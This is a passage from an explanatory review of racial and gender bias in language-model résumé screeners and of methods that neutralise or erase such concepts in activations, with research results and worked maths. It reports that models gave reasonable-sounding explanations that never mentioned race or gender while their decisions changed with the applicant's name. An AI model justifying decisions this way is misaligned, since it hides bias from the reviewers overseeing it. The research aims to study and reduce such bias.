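The method that Karvonen and Marks apply to hiring comes from Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose's *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024). Deleting a direction sets every activation's component along it to zero, which assumes that zero means the concept is absent. Marshall and colleagues see no justification for this assumption, because typical activations often lie far from zero and most behaviours in a model are normally present to some degree. They instead measure each activation from a chosen reference point. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant comes from the reference point.

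Karvonen and Marks carry out the edit in four steps:

1. Run short decision scenarios with Black and White, or male and female, applicants through the model. At each layer, average the activations for each group over all tokens.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, and divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation. Rescale the resulting list to length 1. This is the direction, u.
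3. Find the reading of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint of the two readings. This is the neutral value, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every token's activations at every layer to the neutral value, once for race and once for gender.

For activations v, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the reading along the direction. Suppose men's average reading is 3 and women's is 1, so the midpoint is 2. An applicant whose reading is 2.6 moves to 2. With just two activations and u = (0.6, 0.8), that applicant might have v = (3, 1), since 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The edit subtracts 0.6 × u and gives (2.64, 0.52). Deletion subtracts 2.6 × u and gives (1.44, −1.08), with a reading of 0.

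Both edits give every applicant the same reading. But 2 lies between the two groups' averages, in a range the model often encounters. Because 0 is below even the lower average and typical of neither group, later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process. This may explain why, in preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, though it worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, so zero may be especially far from their normal range.

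Ordinary steering would not close the gap between the group averages, because it shifts every reading by the same amount. For example, subtracting 1 from every reading turns averages of 3 and 1 into 2 and 0, which still differ by 2.

Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint themselves. Marshall and colleagues wanted to switch a behaviour on or off, so they used the average activations without the behaviour as their reference point. Neither men nor women are the natural "off" state for gender, and using one group as the reference would make the screener treat every applicant as a member of that group.

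In one respect this edit is closer to erasure than its aim suggests, because once every applicant has a reading of 2, a probe that uses only u can't detect gender. The model keeps the concept only in the parts of the activations that u doesn't capture. Some of it probably remains there, because the rescaling in step 2 turns u slightly away from the line between the two group averages. The averages can therefore still differ after the edit, and the LEACE condition need not hold. The main difference from erasure is that the edit is judged by whether decisions change with the name, not by whether a probe can find gender.

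### Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests

The tests used 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity, and the main results average over all four. These instructions appeared to work in the simple version of the tests, where interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

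Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by naming an employer, such as Meta or General Motors, and adding a job location and text from the company's public careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the realistic prompts, averaged gaps reached 12 points, and gaps for single instructions reached 15. Gender gaps were usually smaller and always favoured women.

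It was hard to predict which prompts would cause bias. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Meta's careers page has phrases about people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favour minority candidates. The researchers deleted every such phrase, and the gaps stayed about the same.

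Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no case in which a model's written reasoning mentioned race or gender as a reason for its decision. The researchers also checked 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's identity changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and again found none. In one pair, the same résumé described a long career in military IT. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model offered an interview and called the skills transferable. It rejected the applicant under the name Todd Baker, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

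Editing the activations reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. The directions used for the edit came from short scenarios that another AI model had written about many kinds of decisions, so the edit had to generalise to real résumés and long company descriptions.

The models' preference for graduates of historically Black colleges appeared in a further test. The researchers removed the names and added one line to each résumé saying that the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard in Washington and Morehouse in Atlanta, with two mostly White colleges of broadly similar standing in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory. An alumni network can suggest things besides race, such as prestige, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. The better evidence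 that they did is that the edit removed most of the gap, even though it was built without any college data. This result also suggests that the edit can counter at least some of the proxies for race that remain in an anonymised résumé.

The cost varied between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and the share of candidates that each model accepted in the realistic setting:

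| Model | MMLU before → after | Candidates accepted before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The losses on MMLU range from 0.1 to 3.7 points, but the changes in acceptance rates are a bigger concern. They were at most 1.8 points in the simple setting, and Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. If half the candidates face a 15-point disadvantage, raising them to the level of the other half lifts the overall rate by only 7.5 points. The edit apparently made this model more likely to accept any candidate, perhaps because the directions encode something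 besides race and gender. A company that interviews a fixed number of people could correct for this by ranking candidates, but it should expect an edited screener to apply a different standard.

MMLU also doesn't measure whether the edited model still uses gender where it should. A screener that no longer favours Ms Jones but addresses her as "Mr Jones" would not lose any points for that mistake.

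### An edit that depended on the prompt

An earlier attempt to neutralise race had more mixed results. Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* used two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, and short invented profiles of university and job applicants. It searched for the part of the activations that controls the effect of a name, rather than subtracting averages. The procedure copies part of one applicant's activations into another's. Training adjusts which part to copy so that the model answers as it would if the second applicant had the first one's name. For Gemma, the answers matched 85% of the time in admissions and 84% in hiring. The part that worked best had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions.

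Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in those 500 dimensions with the average over Asian, Black, Latino and White applicants, which extends the idea of a midpoint to four groups. Their bias score runs from 0 to 50 and measures how much the decision on the same profile varies with race. In Gemma, the score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. In LLaMA, it fell by 32% in admissions, but the edit failed in hiring.

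Deleting the 500 dimensions worked even better in admissions, where Gemma's score fell to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions made the model reject everyone in both tasks, so the hiring result probably came from the damage of zeroing a quarter of the activations rather than from removing information about race.

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether the part they found in one setting would work in others:

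- Applied to hiring, Gemma's admissions edit lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised the acceptance rate by only 4 points.
- When the profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.
- When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. Replacing the whole layer with an average did about as well, so the success says little about the race dimensions.

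Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures, which is one reason they took their directions from a separate dataset. Their edit transferred much better. They used larger models and one direction per attribute, and they edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited the last token at a single layer. We can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered. A search over 500 dimensions may fit the wording of its training prompts too closely. Until someone separates these explanations, a company would be wise to retest its edit whenever it rewrites its prompt.

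### Where the effect on decisions comes from

If the problem is a concept's effect on decisions rather than the concept itself, it helps to know which stage of training produces that effect. Language models first learn to predict ordinary text. Alignment training then uses selected examples and human preferences to make them follow instructions and behave acceptably. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares models before and after alignment training. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations, based on résumés that openly stated gender, race and disability.

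Across 20 aligned models, female candidates were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more likely than White ones. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be chosen. In ten matched pairs of models, alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and increased the disability penalty by 152%.

Alignment made the models much more responsive to résumés in general, including to demographic information. Before alignment, the models gave almost no weight to anything on the résumé, and alignment also increased the weight they gave to qualifications, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the weight on gender and race grew by roughly 10% to 50%, while the weight on disability shrank.

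Wang and colleagues also found the change inside the models. They switched one demographic label on a résumé and measured how far this moved the activations towards choosing that candidate. In Olmo-3-32B, an open model, alignment had little effect on this measure in the early layers. By the last layer, it had shifted the effect of gender and race labels in the candidate's favour and that of disability labels slightly against. This fits the middle position, since it suggests that later training can change what a model does with a concept it already has. Developers could also intervene in the alignment data. In Olmo-3's safety examples, content that argues for equal treatment was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

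Age follows a different pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models with their earlier versions and found that later training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. In the Olmo models, the change came from the training stage that most improved their ability to pick well-matched candidates. An edit for race and gender would not change this bias or the disability penalty. Someone has to think of each attribute, collect examples of it and find its direction before an edit can neutralise it.

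The amount of bias in current models is less clear. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones. The 13 newer models either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no gap on race or gender. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic gap after correction for the number of tests. A candidate's place in a list mattered about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

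However, both audits used short, plain prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias until they made their prompts more realistic. The newer results are encouraging for simple screening, but they don't show how these models would behave with a real employer's long instructions.

### Risks and limits of leaving the concept in place

A model that treats applicants equally may still contain the information it needs to discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. Approval rates were the same, but the distance between the two groups' average activations grew from layer to layer until near the end of the model. When the researchers added the difference between these averages back at a middle layer, they could reverse nearly all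 decisions of certain kinds. The effect was strong when they pushed one group's applications towards the other, but small in the opposite direction.

This result is weakened by the size of the push. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40, far more than a real name would cause. The result shows that the direction can control the decision, but not that it does so in normal use. Their other two tests are more worrying. In one, another language model repeatedly reworded the prompt and found versions that produced significant bias against Black applicants without openly asking for it. In the other, the researchers trained the bias into the model by adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer. An edit that runs with every request might block the reworded prompts, but anyone who can retrain the model can probably also switch off the edit.

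The evidence for affine editing in hiring is also narrow. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open models, because the edit needs access to the activations. They could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not correct it. An employer that rents one of these models would depend on its developer to make the correction. The tests covered one occupation and two groups for each attribute (Black and White, male and female). Nguyen and Tan's averaging is one way to include more groups, but age is continuous, so a single midpoint has no obvious meaning for it.

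The tests were also simpler than real hiring. They mostly left out detailed job descriptions and covered only the decision to interview, while a company might also use a model to rank finalists or look through applicants' social media.

For some attributes, cancelling every effect would be the wrong goal. Wang and colleagues note that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation and not just identical treatment. A screener that ignored an applicant's disability would not penalise her for it, but it might fail to arrange the interview in a building she can enter.

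## Whether an erased concept is gone or only harder to read

LEACE and the other linear methods hide a concept only from linear probes. A slightly more complicated probe may still read it perfectly.

### How a concept survives linear erasure

Suppose a résumé screener has a single activation left after erasure. Its value is −1 or +1 for men and −3 or +3 for women, with each group split evenly between its two values. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing left to change. A linear probe can only multiply the value by a weight and add a constant. Any weight that raises the score of the women at +3 lowers the score of the women at −3 by the same amount. Training therefore sets the weight to zero, and the probe gives every applicant a 50% chance of being a woman.

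But men's values are always 1 or -1, and women's are always 3 or -3. A probe that ignores the minus sign and checks whether the value is above 2 classifies every applicant correctly. Even a cut-off at 2 on the original value would classify 75% of applicants correctly, because groups with equal averages can still exceed a cut-off at different rates.

A neural network can compute a number's absolute value with two units, one that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values. Language models have thousands of such units in each layer, so later layers could recover gender from activations even when no linear test can detect it.

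Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks as probes on real data before and after LEACE:

| Data | Concept | Before | After LEACE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Dialect | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |
| Biographies (BERT) | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | Male- or female-leaning | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |

The tweet labels separate African-American English from Standard American English, and researchers often use them as a stand-in for race.

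LEACE made gender harder to read in the biographies. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the gender labels to someone who has the activations and a probe that learns as the labels arrive. For 100,000 biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. Sending the labels without the activations would take about 100 kilobits, so the activations still contained most of the information about gender.

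### The dispute over adversarial training

Researchers had already run into hidden leftovers with adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to judge a tweet's mood or to predict whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race, gender or age, and training adjusted the network to make the adversary fail:

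network's loss = task loss − adversary's loss

They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, which looked like success. They then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier on its activations. For mood and race, the adversary scored 49.0% and the fresh classifier 56.0%, although both had the same design and used the same data. The other settings gave similar results:

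| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

One possible explanation is that the network keeps changing while the adversary learns, so training only has to counter the adversary's current guesses. The fresh classifier is trained after the network has stopped changing.

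Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the network had removed the information only from the tweets it trained on. They trained new classifiers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the network had not fully removed the information even from its training data. On 166,000 new tweets, a new classifier identified race 59.7% of the time. Larger adversaries, more weight on the adversary's loss and groups of several adversaries all helped in some settings, but none removed the attributes completely. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should check the adversary's score with a separate classifier instead of trusting it.

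A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, with Elazar among them, examined what such classifiers had learned. Some correlations hold almost everywhere, such as the link between the phrase "as a mother" and gender. Others hold only in one kind of text, and some are accidents of a particular sample. A classifier that relied on the first kind should also work on other people's writing. The group trained gender and age classifiers on the original Twitter collection and tested them elsewhere without retraining. "Plain" below means a network without adversarial training:

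| Test data | Age, plain | Age, adversarial | Gender, plain | Gender, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Twitter, 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Twitter, another labelled set | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

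The results were close to 50%, except for age on the blogs. The classifiers failed on new data even when the network had been trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leak was specific to the original sample and would not bias the network's decisions about new people.

The two results are compatible. Elazar and Goldberg showed that an adversary can fail to find a concept that is still readable. Barrett and colleagues showed that a classifier can score a few points above chance on one sample without having found anything general about gender or age, so testers need data from other sources.

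Their result doesn't show that the information was absent from the new samples, because they reused old classifiers. A classifier trained on the blogs might have found a different pattern in the same network's activations. They also didn't retest race, which had some of the largest leaks. Sampling accidents alone can hardly explain the later R-LACE tests, where a new classifier recovered gender almost perfectly after adversarial training.

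### Measuring every kind of dependence

To stop every probe from detecting a concept, an erasure method needs a goal that doesn't depend on any particular probe. Matching a few more averages between groups isn't enough. Suppose men's activations are always −2 or +2, equally often. Three quarters of women have an activation of 0, and the rest have −4 or +4, equally often. Both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 4, yet anyone who knows the possible values can tell the groups apart perfectly.

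Some earlier methods convert the activations into a long list of nonlinear features and apply linear erasure to that list. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against probes that are linear in those features. A probe that transforms the features again may still recover the concept.

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, measures dependence by comparing applicants in pairs. A common choice for the similarity of two applicants' activations, x and x′, is

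similarity(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. If activations carry no information about gender, applicants of the same gender are on average no more similar than applicants of different genders. The estimate from n applicants is

HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(K H L H)

K is a table of the similarities between all pairs of applicants. L is a table with 1 where two applicants have the same gender and 0 elsewhere. H subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace adds up the products of matching entries. With equal numbers of women and men, this simplifies to

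HSIC = ¼ × (average similarity within genders − average similarity between genders)

where the first average includes each applicant's similarity to themselves.

If men are at −1 and +1, women are at −3 and +3, and 2σ² is 4, the average similarity is 0.59 within genders and 0.19 between them. HSIC is then about 0.10, even though both groups have a mean of 0. If the women were also at −1 and +1, the average similarity would be 0.68 both within and between genders, and HSIC would be 0.

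With this kind of similarity measure, HSIC is zero across a whole population only if activations and gender are independent. This independence is called nonlinear guardedness, and it means that no probe of any kind can succeed. A developer has only a sample, so they can only estimate HSIC.

### Density matching and Obliviator

Saillenfest and Lemberger use a close relative of HSIC called the maximum mean discrepancy:

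MMD² = average similarity of two women + average similarity of two men − 2 × average similarity of a woman and a man

Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that keeps a chosen number of directions and minimizes this quantity, so that the two groups have nearly the same distribution. This is called density matching.

On the biographies, the researchers kept 150 of BERT's 768 directions. After density matching alone, a nonlinear probe still predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy. Running LEACE first lowered this to 55.9%, against a baseline of 53.5%. They think density matching is poor at removing strong linear signals, so it helps to run linear erasure first. But a projection can only delete whole directions, and this limited erasure on the tweets. Even when the same combination kept only 15 of 300 directions, the probe still identified dialect with 57.2% accuracy, against a baseline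 of 50%.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses nonlinear transformations instead of a projection and removes the concept gradually. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train a small network, the encoder, to produce new activations that have low HSIC with gender and high HSIC with the information worth keeping.
2. Find functions of the new activations that correlate as strongly as possible with the information worth keeping and have no covariance with gender. The outputs of these functions are the input to the next round.

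The loss in the first step is

loss = HSIC(new, gender) − a × HSIC(new, original) − b × HSIC(new, round's input) − c × HSIC(new, task label)

where a, b and c set how strongly to protect each kind of information. Without task labels, the last term drops out. HSIC combines many separate patterns into one number, so the encoder can lower its loss by sacrificing faint but useful ones, such as a weak clue to someone's profession. The second step makes these patterns more prominent before the next round of erasure. It has an exact solution, while the first needs ordinary neural-network training.

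Akbari and colleagues tested the result of each round of erasure with several nonlinear probes and reported the accuracy of the best one. On the biographies and two tweet datasets, they kept erasing until that accuracy was close to the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The best of the older methods left accuracy 8 to 14 points above that baseline.

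Those gaps depend partly on the test. On the biographies, two of the older methods, FaRM and KRaM, finished at least 8 points above the baseline in Akbari and colleagues' tests but only about 5 and 3 points above it in Saillenfest and Lemberger's. Stronger probes or different versions of the methods could explain the difference. A leakage figure means little without a description of the probe that produced it.

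### The 2026 autoencoder method

Obliviator has no theorem to show that its rounds end in complete erasure. In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler method that comes with a theorem. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then reconstruct them:

1. The encoder turns the activations x into a code z of 512 numbers.
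2. The decoder receives z and the person's gender, and tries to reconstruct x.
3. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the reconstruction error and the dependence between z and gender:

loss = ‖x − reconstructed x‖² + λ × HSIC(z, gender)

The decoder receives gender separately, so the code only needs to contain the other information required for a good reconstruction. After training, the developer uses z in place of x.

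For the theorem, let C be gender and U everything else worth keeping. The theorem assumes that C and U together determine the activations, that both can be recovered from the activations, and that U is independent of C. If the decoder reconstructs x perfectly and z is independent of C, then

I(x; z) = H(x | C) = H(U)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and I measures how much information two quantities share. The proof starts from the fact that, when z is independent of C,

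I(x; z) = H(x | C) − H(x | z, C)

Perfect reconstruction means that z and C together leave no uncertainty about x, so the last term is zero. Once gender is fixed, x and U determine each other, and U doesn't depend on gender, so the remaining term equals H(U). If U were one of eight equally likely career histories, the code would hold all three bits of U and nothing about gender. A corollary is that no other code computed from x and independent of gender can hold more information about x.

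The theorem assumes that the code is independent of gender and doesn't show that training will make it so. Under that assumption, every probe must fail by definition. The theorem does show that complete erasure need not destroy anything else. Simai and colleagues say that their guarantee describes ideal conditions, which ordinary training on a finite sample may not reach.

The assumption that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping is also false for most real uses. In the biographies, nurses are more likely to be women, so profession carries information about gender. A code that preserves profession perfectly therefore cannot be independent of gender.

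Simai and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data with a four-class concept and three other factors. They gradually tied one factor to the concept, from no connection to complete dependence. Probes for the concept stayed at the 25% chance level on the code throughout. The two unconnected factors remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the connected one gradually faded from the code. The harm from a wrong assumption therefore seems to be gradual and limited to the connected factor, at least in a simulation with 16 activations.

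On real data, the researchers trained three further kinds of probe on the finished codes. The nearest-neighbour probe classifies each person by the labels of those with the most similar codes, and the support vector machine draws a curved boundary between the groups:

| Data and concept | Four-layer network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
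| Tweets (mention task), dialect | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| Tweets (mood task), dialect | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

On the biographies, the network was 1.9 points above the baseline, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe was 45 points above it after LEACE. That is a large improvement, even allowing for the different probes. But on the mention task, the network found only 2.8 points of leakage and the nearest-neighbour probe found 7.2, so a tester who used only the network would have missed more than half of the leakage. Each configuration was trained five times, and the reported results come from the run with the best balance between erasure and usefulness, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

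### What failed probes prove

A probe that succeeds on fresh data shows that the information is present, but a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, with a certain amount of data and training, didn't find it. Trying more kinds of probe makes it less likely that an easy leak is missed, but it can't rule out every possible way of recovering the information.

Even a varied set of probes can fail to detect a concept that is fully present. Suppose a woman's résumé always produces an odd number of positive values among 20 activations and a man's always produces an even number, and the signs are otherwise random. Knowing any 19 of the signs doesn't help predict gender. A nearest-neighbour probe would need examples of most of the million or so possible patterns, but someone who knew the rule could read gender perfectly. A model is unlikely to develop this code by chance.

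A reversible edit doesn't destroy any information, so someone who knows how the developer edited the activations can also undo it. Simai and colleagues tested this with toxic and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Fresh probes identified toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before any edit. After an edit that matched the average and spread of the two groups, accuracy fell to 71.3%, but undoing the edit raised it to 84.9%. The autoencoder has no inverse because its code has far fewer numbers than the original activations. Accuracy after its edit was 77.1%. Much of the remaining accuracy may have come from the topics of the prompts, since topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time.

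### Tests without probes

HSIC can also serve as a test that trains no classifier. Simai and colleagues computed it on held-out tweets, then shuffled the dialect labels 500 times and recomputed it each time. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples of each size:

| Data | Activations | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
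|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task | Original BERT | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention task | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Mood task | Original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mood task | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If erasure were complete, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. The results at 5,000 tweets therefore show that some information about dialect remained. A test on only 1,000 tweets would have missed it, so a report of no detected dependence should always include the sample size. On the mood task, the test detected dependence even though the three probes were within about a point of the baseline. The test uses HSIC, which the erasure method was trained to reduce, so a test based on a different measure would be a more independent check.

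Levy and colleagues recommend what they call indicator tasks, which look directly at the arrangement of the vectors. They used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for words that aren't explicitly gendered, and compared a linear probe with two indicators:

| Test | Before | After R-LACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| Association with career and family words (WEAT) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
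| Gender lean of a word and its neighbours, correlation | 0.638 | 0.601 |

WEAT measures whether male-leaning words are closer to career words and female-leaning words are closer to family words. A score above 0.8 counts as high. The other indicator checks whether words that originally leaned towards one gender still have many words that leaned the same way among their 100 nearest neighbours. The linear probe could no longer detect gender, but both indicators barely changed.

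Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear traces of gender. This fits the neighbour result, but WEAT compares group averages of a nearly linear score, so its high value may mean that R-LACE left some difference between the groups' average vectors that the probe did not detect. The neighbour result may not reflect remaining gender information either, because "nurse" and "receptionist" could stay close together if both jobs involve dealing with the public.

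Indicators can also miss a concept, because someone has to choose what they compare. When Levy and colleagues ran WEAT with words for art and mathematics or science instead of family and career, they found no bias even before erasure, although the linear probe predicted gender almost perfectly from the same vectors.

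## Whether a model can rebuild an erased concept from its correlates

After an edit erases an applicant's gender from a résumé screener's activations, the screener may still be able to infer it from related details. The independence theorem rules this out only if everything the screener uses after the edit is independent of gender, and some clues nearly always remain. Proxies such as hobbies stay in the résumé, and later layers can recompute what the edit removed from an earlier one. A classifier can also recover gender by comparing several scores, even when each score has the same average for women and men.

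### How weak clues add up

Suppose half the applicants are women, and five details on each résumé hint at the applicant's gender. Each detail is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A screener that follows the majority is right when at least three of the five are:

Pr(correct) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

Deleting the line that states the applicant's gender doesn't affect this result, because the vote never used that line. Deleting one of the five details lowers accuracy only from 84% to 78%, if the screener breaks ties at random. Accuracy would be 92% with 11 such details and 97% with 21.

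Real clues overlap, so they add less than this. If all five details were versions of the same fact, the vote would be right only 70% of the time. An eraser such as LEACE also works better than deleting fields one by one. If it acts on all five details together, it gives each the same average for women and men, so a linear probe gains nothing from weighting them. The danger is greatest when a developer removes a few fields by hand, or edits one place in the model while the same clues survive elsewhere.

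### Anonymised résumés

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much remains after a company removes names and other identifiers. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write one résumé for each. They added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. They made five versions for each combination of job, ethnic group and gender, for a total of 4,000 résumés. All résumés for the same job had identical qualifications.

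When the researchers asked language models to name the applicant's ethnicity and gender, the models were nearly always right. The F1 score, which counts both missed cases and wrong guesses and equals 1 for a perfect result, was between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The researchers then removed the clues step by step for one model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| Clues on the résumé | F1 for gender | F1 for ethnicity |
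|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Languages | 0.47 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| All four | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Each further kind of clue made gender easier to infer, as in the majority vote. The model could infer ethnicity from languages alone, since an applicant who speaks Tamil is probably Indian. A company that deleted the languages might still not hide ethnicity, because the model might infer it from other clues, such as volunteering at a mosque. The table has no results for this case because the researchers always removed languages last.

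The clues also affected the models' decisions. In one test, 18 models compared each résumé with a copy without the added section. In another, they scored every résumé separately, and the researchers checked which ones got the top score for each job. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. Résumés that suggested the applicant was a Chinese man ranked highest overall, and those that suggested an Indian or Malay applicant tended to rank lowest.

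A model might favor some of these details for reasons unrelated to ethnicity or gender. A robotics club, for example, suggests technical ability. Tan and colleagues therefore made a set of résumés that differed only in the language listed, for jobs that didn't require a particular language. All four models they tested chose the résumé listing Mandarin most often. But the models might have favored Mandarin as a business skill, so the result doesn't prove that ethnicity influenced their choices.

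The clues were deliberately stereotypical, such as building computers for men and baking for women, and 32 volunteers could also identify the groups almost perfectly. Real résumés would probably reveal less, but the result agrees with Karvonen and Marks's finding that models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges when the résumés had no names.

### Race in medical images

On a résumé, a person can at least see the likely proxies. Medical images are harder, because radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained image classifiers to predict the race that patients had reported, and then tried to find out what the classifiers were using:

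| Information given to the classifier | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age and breast density | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |

The obvious proxies for race, even in combination, explain little of the models' ability to predict it from X-rays. Removing bone density information hardly changed their performance, and in most cases one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72, still above the 0.5 expected from chance. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that accounted for the signal, so a developer who wants to remove race from these images doesn't know what to delete.

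Models can predict some demographic traits from medical images better than others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, especially at other hospitals, and seemed to infer it from proxies, meaning other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the problem extends beyond images.

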